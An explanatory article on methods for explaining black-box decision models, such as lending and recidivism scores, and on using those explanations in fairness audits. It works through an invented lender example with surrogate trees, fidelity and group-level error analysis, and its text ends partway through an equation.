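# Explaining black-box decision models and using the explanations in audits

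## What a black-box model is and why its decisions need explaining

In machine learning, a black box is a model whose outputs people can observe but whose reasoning they cannot follow. Lenders use such models to approve or refuse loans, and courts in several US states use them to assess the risk that a defendant will commit another crime. Researchers have developed many methods for explaining what these models do. Regulators, journalists and the firms themselves can use these explanations in an audit, a structured check of a decision system against a stated standard. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, dates the field to at least the early 1990s. Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, group the field's methods by the four problems they address, which range from imitating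 a whole model to building a readable one in its place.

### Classifiers and how they learn

Most of these models are classifiers, which map a record to a class, such as "approve" or "refuse". The record consists of features, the individual inputs to the model, such as income, postcode and number of past loans. Guidotti and colleagues write a classifier as a function b, where b(x) is the class it returns for the record x.

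A learning algorithm derives the classifier from past records with known outcomes, so nobody has to write it by hand. A lender might supply the files of several thousand earlier borrowers, showing who repaid, and the algorithm adjusts the classifier until its outputs match those outcomes as closely as possible. The developer then runs the classifier on a second set of records, not used in training, and counts the correct answers.

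A model learns whatever patterns its training records contain, including accidental ones. Guidotti and colleagues cite an image classifier that recognised wolves solely by the snow in the background. If the records contain decisions made by prejudiced people, the model can learn the prejudice as though it were a general rule.

### Complexity and secrecy

Rudin calls a model a black box if its function is too complicated for any human to understand or if its owner keeps the function secret.

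ResNet, a popular image classifier, has about 50 million learned parameters and performs some 10 billion arithmetic operations to classify one picture (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, *Explaining Explanations*, 2018). Anyone with a copy of the model can inspect all of these numbers and still not know why it classified a picture as a dog. Consumer lending has also moved toward such models. The lender Affirm now uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, to decide on loans at US checkouts, according to PYMNTS's *Affirm Rebuilds Underwriting to Approve Borrowers a Credit Score Can’t See* (2026).

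Lenders accept this because complex models can predict better. Alcarva (2026), in *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, compared models on 20,000 applications to a digital lender in southern Europe. The models were compared by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random borrower who repaid. Random guessing scores 0.5. A logistic regression, which is a weighted sum of the features, scored 0.734, and a neural network scored 0.792. Rudin disputes that such gains are typical when the features are already meaningful.

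Even a formula with five terms is a black box to everyone else if its owner keeps it secret, and that may include the firm that uses it. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, found that 75% of firms already used AI and that a third of the uses came from third parties. Tom Mutton of the Bank told a UK Parliament committee that only 34% of management felt they fully understood the complexities of their models.

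### The cases behind the 2018 survey

Guidotti and colleagues motivate their survey with real cases, the oldest of which predates modern machine learning. St George's Hospital Medical School in London used a computer program to decide which applicants to interview for student places (the survey mistakenly calls them job applicants). Lowry and Macpherson (1988) describe the case in a British Medical Journal editorial, *A blot on the profession*. A member of staff wrote the program to save work and make selection more consistent, and modified it until, by 1979, its scores had a 90–95% correlation with the selection panel's gradings. By 1982 it did all the initial selection. The application form did not mention race, so the program used surname and place of birth to infer it. Women and members of racial minorities had a lower chance of an interview whatever their academic record, and as many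 as 60 of 2,000 applicants a year may have missed one solely because of their sex or race. A minister told Parliament that the school accepted that the bias was proven (Hansard, the official record of debates, 1988).

The program's main merit was that it closely matched the panel's decisions, but this also meant that it reproduced the panel's prejudice. Staff at the school could have found out what the program contained, yet according to *A Blot on the Profession* many had no idea. In *How the machine thinks*, Burrell describes a similar problem, opacity as technical illiteracy, which she distinguishes from deliberate secrecy and from the opacity of machine learning itself.

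COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending, is opaque in both of Rudin's senses. Its maker, Northpointe, computes it from 137 questions and does not publish the calculation. For ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, reporters obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who faced new charges within two years. Among defendants who did not reoffend, 44.9% of black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants had been labeled higher risk. Among those who did reoffend, 28.0% of black defendants and 47.7% of white defendants had been labeled lower risk. None of the 137 questions is about race. ProPublica also reported that, after controlling for criminal history, age and gender, black defendants were still 45% more likely to be predicted to commit a future crime. Northpointe rejected the analysis.

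Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) also objected to ProPublica's analysis, on different grounds, in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*. They partly reconstructed the COMPAS score and found that it seems to fall with age along a bent line, although Northpointe's documentation describes a straight one. ProPublica's test had assumed the straight line. Once they subtracted the bent line, they no longer needed race to explain the score. They also showed that a model with age as its only feature is as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure. Their objection doesn't affect the error rates, which anyone can count from scores and arrests. The cause of the difference in those rates remains unsettled because, as Rudin and colleagues concede, only the designers of COMPAS could confirm the reconstruction.

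The public could see where Amazon offered same-day delivery but not how it chose those areas. Bloomberg mapped the service in 2016 and found that in cities including Atlanta, Chicago, Dallas and Washington, black residents were about half as likely as white residents to live where it was available. MIT Technology Review's *Amazon Prime or Amazon Redline?* (2016) adds that Roxbury, a mostly black district, was the only part of the Boston area without it. Amazon said the excluded areas typically had too few members of Prime, its subscription scheme, and GeekWire reported that Bloomberg had no evidence that the company considered race. Choosing areas by membership density could still produce the racial disparity if density acts as a proxy, a permitted feature that carries information about a protected characteristic such as race.

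Amazon soon promised to cover every ZIP code in its 27 same-day cities, according to Engadget's *Amazon promises to eliminate racial gaps in delivery areas* (2016). But in mid-2022 it stopped using its own vans in two mostly black ZIP codes of Washington, and the city sued, complaining that customers had paid full price without learning of the change. Amazon cited driver safety, according to Hadero's *Lawsuit* (2024). People, not a classifier, made this second decision. Amazon ended the exclusion in April 2026 and settled for $8.25 million that October, according to a statement by the attorney general reprinted in *DC AG* (Prince Of Petworth, 2026).

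The survey's credit example needs a correction. It cites a study of 500,000 consumers, 29% of whom had scores at least 50 points apart at the three big US credit bureaus, and infers that the scoring systems must be biased or highly arbitrary. The figure comes from Consumer Federation of America's *Millions of Americans Jeopardized by Inaccurate Credit Scores* (2002), which covers 502,623 merged files on a scale from roughly 400 to 800. The average spread was 41 points, and differences in the data explained it. Of 51 files examined closely, 43% contained conflicting reports of how often the consumer had paid 30 days late, and 78% lacked a revolving account in good standing. The researchers acknowledged that 51 files are too few to generalise from, but they do show that one formula can give one person three scores if the three records differ. A borrower wrongly moved from a 6.56% rate to 9.84%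 on a 30-year mortgage of $150,000 would pay $124,067 more in interest. That borrower would have needed to see the record behind the score, because an explanation of the formula alone would not have revealed the error.

### Models that people can read

Some models need no separate explanation. Guidotti and colleagues list three forms that researchers generally accept as understandable.

- A decision tree is a sequence of questions. Each node tests one feature (is income above a threshold?), each branch is an answer, and each leaf at the end gives a class. Every record follows exactly one path.
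- Rules have the form "if income is high and credit history is long, then approve". Two rules in an unordered set may both apply to one record and disagree. An ordered list avoids this, because the first rule that fits decides, but then nobody can read the fifth rule without the four before it.
- A linear model adds up points. The sign of each feature's contribution shows its direction and the size shows its weight.

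Decision trees, linear models and lists of rules can all grow too large to read, so researchers measure their size. They usually measure a tree by its depth, meaning the longest run of questions, a linear model by the number of features with a non-zero weight, and a list of rules by the total number of conditions. That total can overstate the effort of following a decision. Three rules with two conditions each have six conditions, but a record that fits the first rule requires checking only two. Some researchers therefore prefer the average number of conditions checked per record. All these measures are only rough indicators of how easy a model is to understand, and Guidotti and colleagues found no work that had measured how long people take to understand an explanation.

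### The example lender

An invented lender is small enough for every method to run on it by hand. It uses three features, each 1 for yes and 0 for no: high income (I), long credit history (H) and a postcode that the lender has flagged (Z). The model is

score = 30 + 20I + 10H + 20IH − 10Z

and the lender approves at 50 or more. The term 20IH adds its 20 points only when income is high and history is long, so a long history is worth 30 points to an applicant with high income and 10 to anyone else. Three features allow eight combinations.

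| High income (I) | Long history (H) | Flagged postcode (Z) | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 | refuse |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 20 | refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 40 | refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 30 | refuse |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 50 | approve |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 40 | refuse |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 80 | approve |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 70 | approve |

The lender approves a loan only if the applicant has a high income and either a long history or an unflagged postcode. The lender is a black box to its applicants because it keeps this formula secret, so they see only their own details and the decision. Anyone who has the formula can check whether each explanation is correct, which is impossible with COMPAS.

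The example has 1,000 applicants, 500 in group A and 500 in group B. In each group, half have high income and half have a long history, independently of everything else. In group A, 20% live in flagged postcodes, and in group B, 80% do. Half of all applicants therefore live in flagged postcodes, and each row of the table holds 125 people. The lender approves three rows, or 375 applicants. It approves a higher share of group A than of group B.

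### Accuracy and fidelity

One way to explain a black box is to train a surrogate, a simple model that imitates it. A surrogate's fidelity is easy to confuse with its accuracy. Accuracy is the share of records on which a model's output matches what really happened, while fidelity is the share on which the surrogate's output matches the black box's.

Suppose that applicants with a long credit history would repay a loan and that nobody else would. A decision is then correct if it approves someone who would repay or refuses someone who would not. The surrogate "approve everyone with high income" differs from the lender in only one row of the table (high income, short history, flagged postcode), so it agrees on 875 of 1,000 applicants and its fidelity is 87.5%. Its accuracy is only 50%, because income is unrelated to repayment in this example. The surrogate "approve everyone with a long history"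 has an accuracy of 100%, but it differs from the lender in three rows, so its fidelity is 62.5%. The first surrogate tells an auditor more about what this lender does, although a bank looking for good loans would prefer the second.

Fidelity is an average, so even when it is high, the errors may all affect the same people. Rudin objects that if a surrogate agrees with its black box 90% of the time, a tenth of its explanations are wrong, so nobody can safely rely on any one of them. The high-income rule is right about seven rows of the table and wrong about all 125 people in the eighth. One of them is the applicant in the example refusal, who is in group B and has a high income, a short credit history and a flagged postcode. The rule predicts a loan, but the lender's formula gives 30 + 20 − 10 = 40, which is ten points short, so the lender refuses.

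## Choosing what to explain and which kind of method to use

An explanation that suits one question about a model may be useless for another. The high-income rule is a fair summary of the example lender's behaviour, but it gets the example refusal wrong. The first step in choosing a method is therefore to decide what needs explaining. Guidotti and colleagues sorted the methods in their survey by this choice, then by type of explanation, type of black box and type of data. A reader can choose a method by working through these categories in the same order.

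### The four problems

The survey defines each problem as a search for a function. For three of the problems, the function takes the black box b and a set of records D and returns some kind of explanation.

- Explaining the whole model means finding a readable model that imitates b on all records, with a way of drawing explanations from it. For the example lender, the rule "approve if income is high and either the history is long or the postcode is unflagged" would do.
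- Explaining one outcome means finding the reasons for b's decision about a single record x. The definition again calls for a readable imitation of b, but it has to account only for the decision on x. For the example refusal, "refuse if the history is short and the postcode is flagged" is enough.
- Inspecting the model means producing a picture or text that shows how b works or why it returns some outputs more often than others. Nothing has to imitate b. Suppose an auditor gives all 1,000 applicants an unflagged postcode and reruns the lender's model, which then approves 500. With a flagged postcode for everyone, it approves 250. Those two numbers are already a small inspection.
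- Designing a transparent model starts from the records D alone, without b. A learning algorithm uses them to build a model that people can read from the start.

Guidotti and colleagues use the term "reverse engineering" for explaining an existing black box. Typically, researchers send records to the black box, collect its outputs and train a readable model on those outputs instead of on the true outcomes. When researchers build a transparent model instead, there is no black box to imitate, so only the model's accuracy matters.

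### Types of explanation, model and data

The survey lists eight types of explanation. Decision trees, rules and feature importance (a weight for each feature) suit tables of records. Saliency masks highlight the parts of an image or text that influenced the output. Sensitivity analysis and partial dependence plots show how the output changes with the inputs. Prototypes are typical example cases, and neuron activations show which parts of a neural network respond to an input.

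A method may work only for one type of black box, such as a neural network or a tree ensemble, which combines the outputs of many decision trees. In practice, whether a method can be used depends on what it needs from the model, even if it was designed for a different type. Craven and Shavlik designed Trepan, a tree-building method from 1996, to explain neural networks, but it only sends records to the network and reads the answers. Guidotti and colleagues point out that it could therefore explain any classifier.

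The type of data narrowed the choice of method much more in 2018 than it does now. The survey's summary table contains 22 methods for explaining whole models and only seven for explaining single outcomes. Five of those seven work only on images or text, which leaves two that could explain a loan refusal to the applicant. Its list of explanation types also omits counterfactual explanations, which show a changed input that would have led to a different decision.

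### How later surveys redrew the map

Three years later, several of the same researchers reorganised the field in *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues, 2021), which starts with the type of data and then lists the explanations available for it. For tables of records, it lists rules and feature importance; for images, saliency maps; and for text, highlighted words. Prototypes and counterfactual explanations are available for all three. This order is more practical for a lender, which knows its data is tabular and can immediately narrow the choice to four kinds of explanation. All seven feature-importance methods that the survey's table lists for tabular data can explain a single decision.

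Schwalbe and Finzel (2023), in *A comprehensive taxonomy for explainable artificial intelligence*, reviewed over 70 surveys and merged their terms into one scheme. It follows the steps of building an explanation system: define the task and how readable the model already is, choose the properties of the explanation method, and choose the measures for evaluating it. The scheme is the most complete of the group, but it does not cover who needs the explanation and why, so it is not enough on its own for choosing a method. Researchers also disagree on the labels. Guidotti and colleagues treat support vector machines, which separate classes by drawing a boundary between them, as black boxes, while Schwalbe and Finzel list them as transparent if the function defining the boundary is simple.

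Recent work mostly simplifies the classification of explanation methods. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) uses three independent axes: whether the explanation is built in or post hoc, whether the method is model-specific or model-agnostic, and whether the explanation is local or global. In *REASONX*, State, Ruggieri and Turini (2026) sort post hoc methods by the last two axes, which they credit to the 2018 survey.

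The shorter classification doesn't distinguish methods that imitate a model from methods that inspect it. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), for example, puts partial dependence plots and global surrogates in the same group. An auditor can calculate a surrogate's fidelity by comparing its decisions with the black box's, but a plot makes no decisions to compare. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) keeps a version of the distinction by separating explanations that consist of a second model from those that consist of approximate values.

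The most useful revision for an audit is *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025), which starts with who needs the explanation, then considers what needs explaining and which methods to use. It compares the methods by scope, focus, dependence on the model and the computing power they need. Its examples come mainly from language processing, but the order works equally well for loan decisions.

### Who is asking and what they want to know

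At least four kinds of people ask questions about a lending model. A refused applicant cares about one decision. The firm's own validator, who checks the model before and during use, cares about all the model's decisions. So does a regulator, who also has a legal standard to apply. An outside researcher often wants to compare groups and usually has the least access.

The EU's AI Act, which classes credit scoring as high-risk, also requires different explanations for different readers. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) sets out what each duty demands. People affected by a decision need a local explanation afterwards (Article 86). Technical documentation needs a global one in advance (Article 11). Firms that use the system need both kinds (Articles 13 and 14). These requirements rule out some methods for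 some duties. A partial dependence plot shows averages, so it cannot explain why one person was refused credit, and a counterfactual explanation of one refusal cannot document a whole model.

Sovrano and colleagues' ranking of ten methods is less convincing. They marked each method from 1 to 5 on properties such as stability, meaning that similar cases get similar explanations. ChatGPT drafted the marks, and the researchers changed all of them. Anchors, a method that finds a short if-then rule for one decision, comes second overall for Article 86, even though it has the lowest possible mark for stability, which the researchers class as mandatory under that article. The overall score is an average, so the brevity of the rules offsets their instability. A firm that treats stability as a requirement should set a minimum mark for it before ranking the methods.

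People rarely phrase their questions in terms of methods. *Addressing the Selection Problem in Explainable AI* (2026) argues that users cannot reliably match a question to a technique, because they would have to understand the techniques before seeing any explanation. Developers know the techniques but may not know what the user wants. Lists of ordinary questions help both groups make the match, and *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) collects the types of question that current methods can answer. These types apply to the example lender as follows.

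- Why? The applicant in the example refusal scored 40 because a short history and a flagged postcode outweighed a high income.
- How to be that? With a long history the same applicant would score 70, and with an unflagged postcode 50. Either is enough for a loan.
- How to still be this? An applicant with high income, a long history and an unflagged postcode scores 80. That person could lose the long history or move to a flagged postcode and still get a loan, but not both.
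- What if? Anyone who can query the model can change the inputs and read the answer.

The right size for an explanation also depends on the user's time and expertise. Guidotti and colleagues contrast a user who must act at once, as in an imminent disaster, with one who is deciding whether to release a loan and has time to study a longer explanation. They add that experts in a field may prefer a larger and more detailed model to a small one. A refused applicant can use one or two reasons, but a validator may want every exception, since omitting some to save reading time would defeat the purpose of the check.

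### What access the questioner has

An auditor's access determines which of the suitable methods they can run. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) describes three levels of access, with a real audit as an example of each.

At the lowest level of access, auditors receive only totals, which can show that groups fare differently but cannot explain individual decisions. In 2021, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights investigated a fraud-detection algorithm for childcare allowances using counts of right and wrong decisions for each gender. It could not query the algorithm and did not have the features of individual cases. The analysis still served as evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings against the government.

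For its study of COMPAS, ProPublica had individual records with scores and later arrests. The number of records matters a great deal in audits that use this kind of data. Zaccour and colleagues simulated audits using data on 25,835 people released on parole in Georgia. The true difference between black and white people in the rate of predicted reoffending was 7 percentage points. With samples of 1,000 people, over 10% of the simulated audits found a difference in the opposite direction. With samples of 500, a quarter did.

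Some auditors cannot get any of a model's decisions to study. The French group La Quadrature du Net knew the general design of a fraud-detection model at the family allowance fund but could not query it. In 2023 the group built a replica and tested it on invented typical cases. Findings from a replica apply to the real model only as far as the two match.

Two questions about access matter greatly to outside auditors: whether they can query the black box at will, and whether they know all the features it uses. Guidotti and colleagues set both aside in their 2018 survey because they found too little published work on them.

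Queries are valuable because they let the auditor choose which combinations of features to test, while a file of past decisions contains only the combinations that real applicants had. Eight queries are enough to learn every decision of the example lender. But a model with 20 yes-or-no features has 1,048,576 combinations, so an auditor with a limited number of queries has to select them carefully and accept some uncertainty.

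Querying a model can also be more useful than inspecting its internals. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained 1,650 small classifiers on artificial data and had a neural network estimate the difference between two groups' average predictions for each one, using 4 to 100 queries per estimate. When this network was large enough, additional queries reduced its average error by 0.04 to 0.10, on a scale where the largest possible difference is 1. Access to the classifiers' internal layers reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03, because the difference being estimated depends only on outputs. Internal access helped much more when the task was to detect false answers from the firm.

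*Pando* (2026) reports a similar limit for explanation tools that read a model's internals. It gave an AI agent ten queries with their answers and asked the agent to predict more of the model's decisions. The tools helped only when they isolated the features that mattered to the decision.

Scores are an easier addition. Schwalbe and Finzel note that many explanation methods for classifiers need the continuous score behind the decision. For the example lender, changing the postcode from flagged to unflagged raises the score by 10 for all four combinations of income and history, but it changes the decision for only one. An auditor who sees only decisions would miss the effect on the other three.

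Unknown features are harder to deal with than a limited number of queries. Guidotti and colleagues warn that a black box may combine what an applicant wrote on the form with data from elsewhere. Zaccour and colleagues found that auditors could usually do without weak features, but missing one important feature could mislead them when they queried the model.

REASONX, a system built by State and colleagues, can answer questions about incompletely described cases if the model is a decision tree or has a faithful tree as its surrogate. For an applicant with a high income, a short history and an unknown postcode, it might answer that the model would approve the application if the postcode is unflagged and refuse it if the postcode is flagged. But the user must already know that postcode is one of the features.

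### From question to method

The table brings these choices together for a lender's records, on the assumption that the lender's answers are honest.

| Question | Kind of method | Least access needed | What more access adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| What rules does the model follow overall? | Surrogate tree or rules | Past decisions with all features | Queries cover combinations missing from the file |
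| How does one feature affect the output? | Inspection, such as a partial dependence plot | Free queries | Scores show effects too small to change a decision |
| Why did this applicant get this decision? | Feature attribution, or a rule for one decision | Free queries, plus a reference population for an attribution | Scores show the size of each contribution |
| What change would have led to a different decision? | Counterfactual explanation | Free queries | Scores show how far away approval is |
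| How did the lender treat similar people? | Prototypes or similar cases | Past decisions with all features | Queries test whether a small difference mattered |
| Do two groups have different approval rates? | Comparison of rates | Totals for each group | Individual records allow comparison of similar applicants |
| Could a readable model do the same job? | Transparent model | Past records with true outcomes | The black box's outputs allow a comparison of accuracy |

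The applicant in the example refusal wants to know how to get a loan. This person has a few minutes to read a letter and no access to the model, so the lender must run the method. According to the table, a counterfactual explanation suits this question. Either of two single changes would reverse the refusal: a long credit history or an unflagged postcode. The credit history is the better one to report, since changing the postcode means moving house. A feature attribution would divide the score among the three features, but the applicant would still have to work out which change was enough.

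Suppose a validator works at a bank that bought the model from a supplier, which keeps the formula secret. The validator can send any record and see its score, and has a week to report on the model as a whole. According to the table, a surrogate tree would suit this task. The validator can get all the model's decisions with eight queries, and a four-leaf tree that tests income, then history, then postcode reproduces them.

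The validator should also inspect the scores, because the bank may change its cutoff, and a tree trained on decisions at the old cutoff doesn't show which applicants the postcode would affect at the new one. At a cutoff of 50 points, the postcode affects the decision only for applicants with high income and a short history. If the bank lowered the cutoff to 40, all of those applicants would get loans, and the postcode would decide the outcome for people with low income and a long history.

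An outside researcher might have a file of all 1,000 decisions that records income, history and group but not postcode, with no way to query the model. The file shows that the lender approved 225 of 500 people in group A and 150 of 500 in group B. To find out why, the researcher trains a surrogate. The best possible rule using only income and history agrees with the lender on 875 applicants. A rule that also uses group, "approve if income is high and either the history is long or the applicant is in group A", agrees on 950.

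The lender's formula does not contain group membership, even though an explanation based on it has a fidelity of 95%. Group predicts the decisions because it is correlated with postcode, which is missing from the file. Among the 125 people in group A with high income and a short history, the lender approved 100 and refused 25, although their visible records are identical. A fixed formula always gives the same answer to the same input, so the lender must be using something that the file leaves out. The researcher can report the difference in approval rates but needs the missing feature to explain it.

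## Approximating the whole model with a small tree or a set of rules

Researchers usually explain a whole model with a surrogate, either a small tree or a set of rules. Training a surrogate is easy, but judging whether it is good enough for an audit is harder, because two surrogates can have the same fidelity to the model and imply very different things about how a lender treats two groups.

### The procedure

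1. Collect inputs. These can be past applications, or invented ones if the auditor can query the black box freely.
2. Run the black box on every input and record its decisions.
3. Fit a small decision tree or a set of rules to those decisions.
4. Measure fidelity on inputs that played no part in the fitting.
5. Report the size of the surrogate beside its fidelity.

The third step uses an ordinary learning algorithm. State and colleagues, for example, fit a tree of depth three to a neural network's decisions.

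Practice varies at the fourth step. Bodria and colleagues define fidelity on the records that trained the surrogate, which favours a surrogate that has memorised them. Johansson, Löfström and Ståhl warn in *Well-Calibrated Rule Extractors* (2022) that high fidelity on training records may not carry over to new ones, so it is safer to measure fidelity on held-out inputs.

Fidelity also depends on the inputs used to measure it. The high-income rule agrees with the example lender on 87.5% of all applicants, but on 95% of group A and only 80% of group B, because the one row of the table that it gets wrong holds 25 people from group A and 100 from group B. An auditor who tested the rule on group A alone would report a fidelity of 95%.

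### How Trepan grows a tree

An ordinary tree learner runs short of data as it goes, because each question divides the records and leaves only a few for choosing the questions near the bottom of the tree. Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* describes Trepan, which avoids this problem because it can always use the black box to label more examples.

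Trepan keeps a list of the leaves it could split and starts with the one that has the highest value of

reach × (1 − fidelity)

where reach is the share of all inputs that arrive at the leaf, and fidelity is the share of those on which the leaf agrees with the network. Suppose Trepan has already asked the example lender's applicants about income. The low-income leaf says "refuse" and is always right, so its value is 0. The high-income leaf receives half of the applicants, says "approve" and is right about 75% of them, so its value is 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125. Trepan splits the high-income leaf next.

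To choose the question, Trepan generates extra inputs that would reach this leaf and has the network label them. It draws each feature's value separately from the training data, so some generated inputs may combine features in ways that are rare in real life. In the experiments, Trepan used at least 1,000 examples to choose each question. It doesn't split a leaf once queries show that nearly all the leaf's inputs get the same class, and it stops growing the tree at a size limit, which Craven and Shavlik set at 15 questions.

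Trepan's questions can take the form "are at least m of these n conditions true?" For the example lender, the first question could be about income and the second about whether the applicant has at least one of a long history and an unflagged postcode. These two questions reproduce every decision, while a tree with one condition per question needs three questions. The reader still has to understand three conditions, so Craven and Shavlik counted conditions as well as questions. They compared Trepan with C4.5, a standard tree learner that uses one condition per question and was trained on the true outcomes.

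| Task | Trepan's fidelity | Trepan's questions | Trepan's conditions | C4.5's questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 94.1% | 11.8 | 20.8 | 17.5 |
| Promoter regions in DNA | 85.7% | 9.2 | 23.8 | 11.2 |
| Protein-coding regions in DNA | 92.4% | 10.0 | 36.0 | 155.0 |
| Votes in the US Congress | 95.9% | 11.2 | 20.8 | 20.1 |

Trepan's trees have fewer questions on all four tasks but more conditions on three of them. They also predicted the true outcomes better than C4.5's trees. On heart disease, for example, Trepan's tree correctly predicted 81.8% of cases, compared with 71.0% for C4.5's tree and 84.5% for the network itself. The fidelity figures are less impressive for an auditor, since the tree for the promoter task disagreed with the network on one case in seven.

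### From rule extraction to CFIRE

Some rule-extraction methods, called open-box methods, translate a network's internal units into rules. Johansson and colleagues note that these methods often reproduce the network exactly, but each works for only one type of model and the rules can be very complex. Craven and Shavlik tried such a method in earlier work and found that the rule sets were typically far too complex to understand. Black-box methods, also called pedagogical methods, learn only from the model's outputs. They work on any model but cannot guarantee a given level of fidelity to it.

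Unlike a tree, a rule set can contain rules that contradict one another or leave some records with no matching rule. Researchers therefore often score rule sets by F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls when rules give wrong answers or leave records unmatched.

Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2025), in *CFIRE*, build rules for a whole model out of explanations of single decisions. Their algorithm handles each class separately:

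- A local explainer, such as LIME, marks the features that mattered to each decision.
- CFIRE looks for sets of features that often matter together.
- For each set, it finds the smallest range of values that contains the records concerned. If those ranges also take in records of another class, a small decision tree divides them further.
- It selects a small number of the resulting rules that together cover the class.

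Suppose the local explainer marked income and history for some of the applicants the example lender approved, and income and postcode for others. CFIRE could then produce two rules, "high income and long history" and "high income and unflagged postcode", which together match the lender's decisions exactly.

Müller and colleagues tested CFIRE on 700 neural networks, 50 for each of 14 datasets. It failed to produce better-than-chance rules for every class in only 13 cases. Researchers can also explain a whole model by pooling the rules that Anchors produces for single decisions. With the same number of rules as CFIRE, Anchors failed in 564 cases.

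CFIRE's rules depend heavily on the local explainer. For one network that predicts who will donate blood, the rules built with LIME used the amount donated and how recent the last donation was. The rules built with another explainer, Integrated Gradients, also used a third feature, time. The LIME rules used recency to identify donors, while the Integrated Gradients rules used it to identify non-donors. The two sets had almost equal F1 scores, 0.899 and 0.895, so the scores are no basis for believing one account over the other.

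Müller, Schneider and colleagues (2026) examined contradictions between rules in *Improving Compactness and Reducing Ambiguity of CFIRE Rule-Based Explanations*. On HELOC, a dataset about home-equity credit, rules built with the explainer KernelSHAP had an F1 of 0.87, yet 79% of records matched rules for both classes. CFIRE settles such conflicts by following the rule that has performed best, but a borrower who reads the matching rules would still find reasons for both approval and refusal. Removing rules that seldom decided a case made the rule sets 31–45% smaller on average across all the datasets and reduced ambiguity by 32–47%, with almost no loss of F1 on new records.

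### Fidelity and size

Pruning worked so well because many of the rules had no effect. Once those rules are removed, higher fidelity usually requires a larger surrogate. On HELOC, CFIRE averaged 14 rules and an F1 of 0.86, while Anchors with no limit on its rules reached 0.89 with 68 rules. Few readers would accept almost five times as many rules for a gain of 0.03.

The same trade-off appears when a language model writes the surrogate. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra study 32 models of stroke patients' outcomes using only queries, then write a formula to imitate each one. On average, its formulas reproduced 97.6% of the variation in the models' scores, compared with 95.9% for an analyst's formulas. But its formulas had a median of 128 terms, compared with 42 for the analyst's. Liu and Yang say that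 people can test such a surrogate, but that a clinician can't read it at a glance.

According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), Vidal and Schiffer showed in 2020 that any ensemble of decision trees can be converted into the smallest single tree that gives identical answers. Even that tree may be too large to read. Vidal and Schiffer also showed that checking whether a given tree matches an ensemble on all inputs is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it quickly in every case.

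A surrogate's fidelity doesn't always rise steadily with its size. For the example lender, a surrogate that refuses everyone has a fidelity of 62.5%. Adding one question, about income, raises it to 87.5%. A second question adds nothing, and a third brings it to 100%. A developer who stopped adding questions as soon as one brought no improvement would keep only the high-income rule and never find out that the lender's model uses the postcode.

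### Three surrogates with the same fidelity

Suppose the developer limits the tree to two questions. The learner splits on income first, because that best separates the lender's approvals from its refusals. History and postcode tie for the second question, because each would produce one leaf in which the lender approves everyone and one in which it approves half. The choice of second question and the label for the evenly divided leaf are therefore both arbitrary, and the learner will end up with one of three rules.

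| Surrogate: approve if | Fidelity | Fidelity in A | Fidelity in B | Approves in A | Approves in B | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income | 87.5% | 95% | 80% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| High income and long history | 87.5% | 80% | 95% | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| High income and unflagged postcode | 87.5% | 95% | 80% | 40% | 10% | 30 |
| Full three-level tree | 100% | 100% | 100% | 45% | 30% | 15 |

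The lender's true approval gap is 15 points. Two of the short rules imply no gap, and the third implies a gap of 30 points. An auditor who saw only the fidelity score would have no reason to prefer any of the three. A tie in the data is enough to cause this, even if nobody intends to mislead.

Such accidents also happen with real data. In *Approximation Trees*, Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018) warn that many published surrogate trees may reflect the particular sample used to build them more than the black box. At each split, they generate labelled inputs until a statistical test shows that a fresh sample would very probably lead to the same question. If two questions are nearly tied, this can take an enormous number of inputs, so they set a maximum and, if they reach it, they use the best question so far. For the example lender, no number of inputs would be enough. *A Generic Approach for Reproducible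 Model Distillation* (2022) repeated the method 100 times on breast cancer data and did not get a stable tree.

In *What will it take to generate fairness-preserving explanations?*, Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2021) show another way a surrogate can misrepresent groups. A model might approve members of one group if they score above 5 and members of the other if they score above 6. A surrogate with a single cutoff for everyone will put it near 5.5 if the groups are equal in size, which is wrong for both. If one group is much larger, the surrogate's cutoff moves toward that group's true cutoff, and the explanation becomes less accurate for the smaller group.

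*The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) measured these differences on four datasets. The largest were in data on law students taking the bar exam, with a neural network as the black box. A surrogate tree's fidelity for the worst-served racial group was 11.5 percentage points below its average, and the shortfall was 13.5 points for an additive model, which sums a separate curve for each feature. In data on reoffending, the shortfall never exceeded one point, so an auditor cannot assume either that the problem is present or that it is absent. The worst-served group was not always the minority.

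### Checking a surrogate before relying on it

A first check is to calculate fidelity separately for each group, but this alone is not enough. The high-income rule and the unflagged-postcode rule both have a fidelity of 95% in group A and 80% in group B, yet one hides the gap and the other doubles it. The direction of the errors explains the difference. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that

surrogate's gap − true gap = average error in A − average error in B

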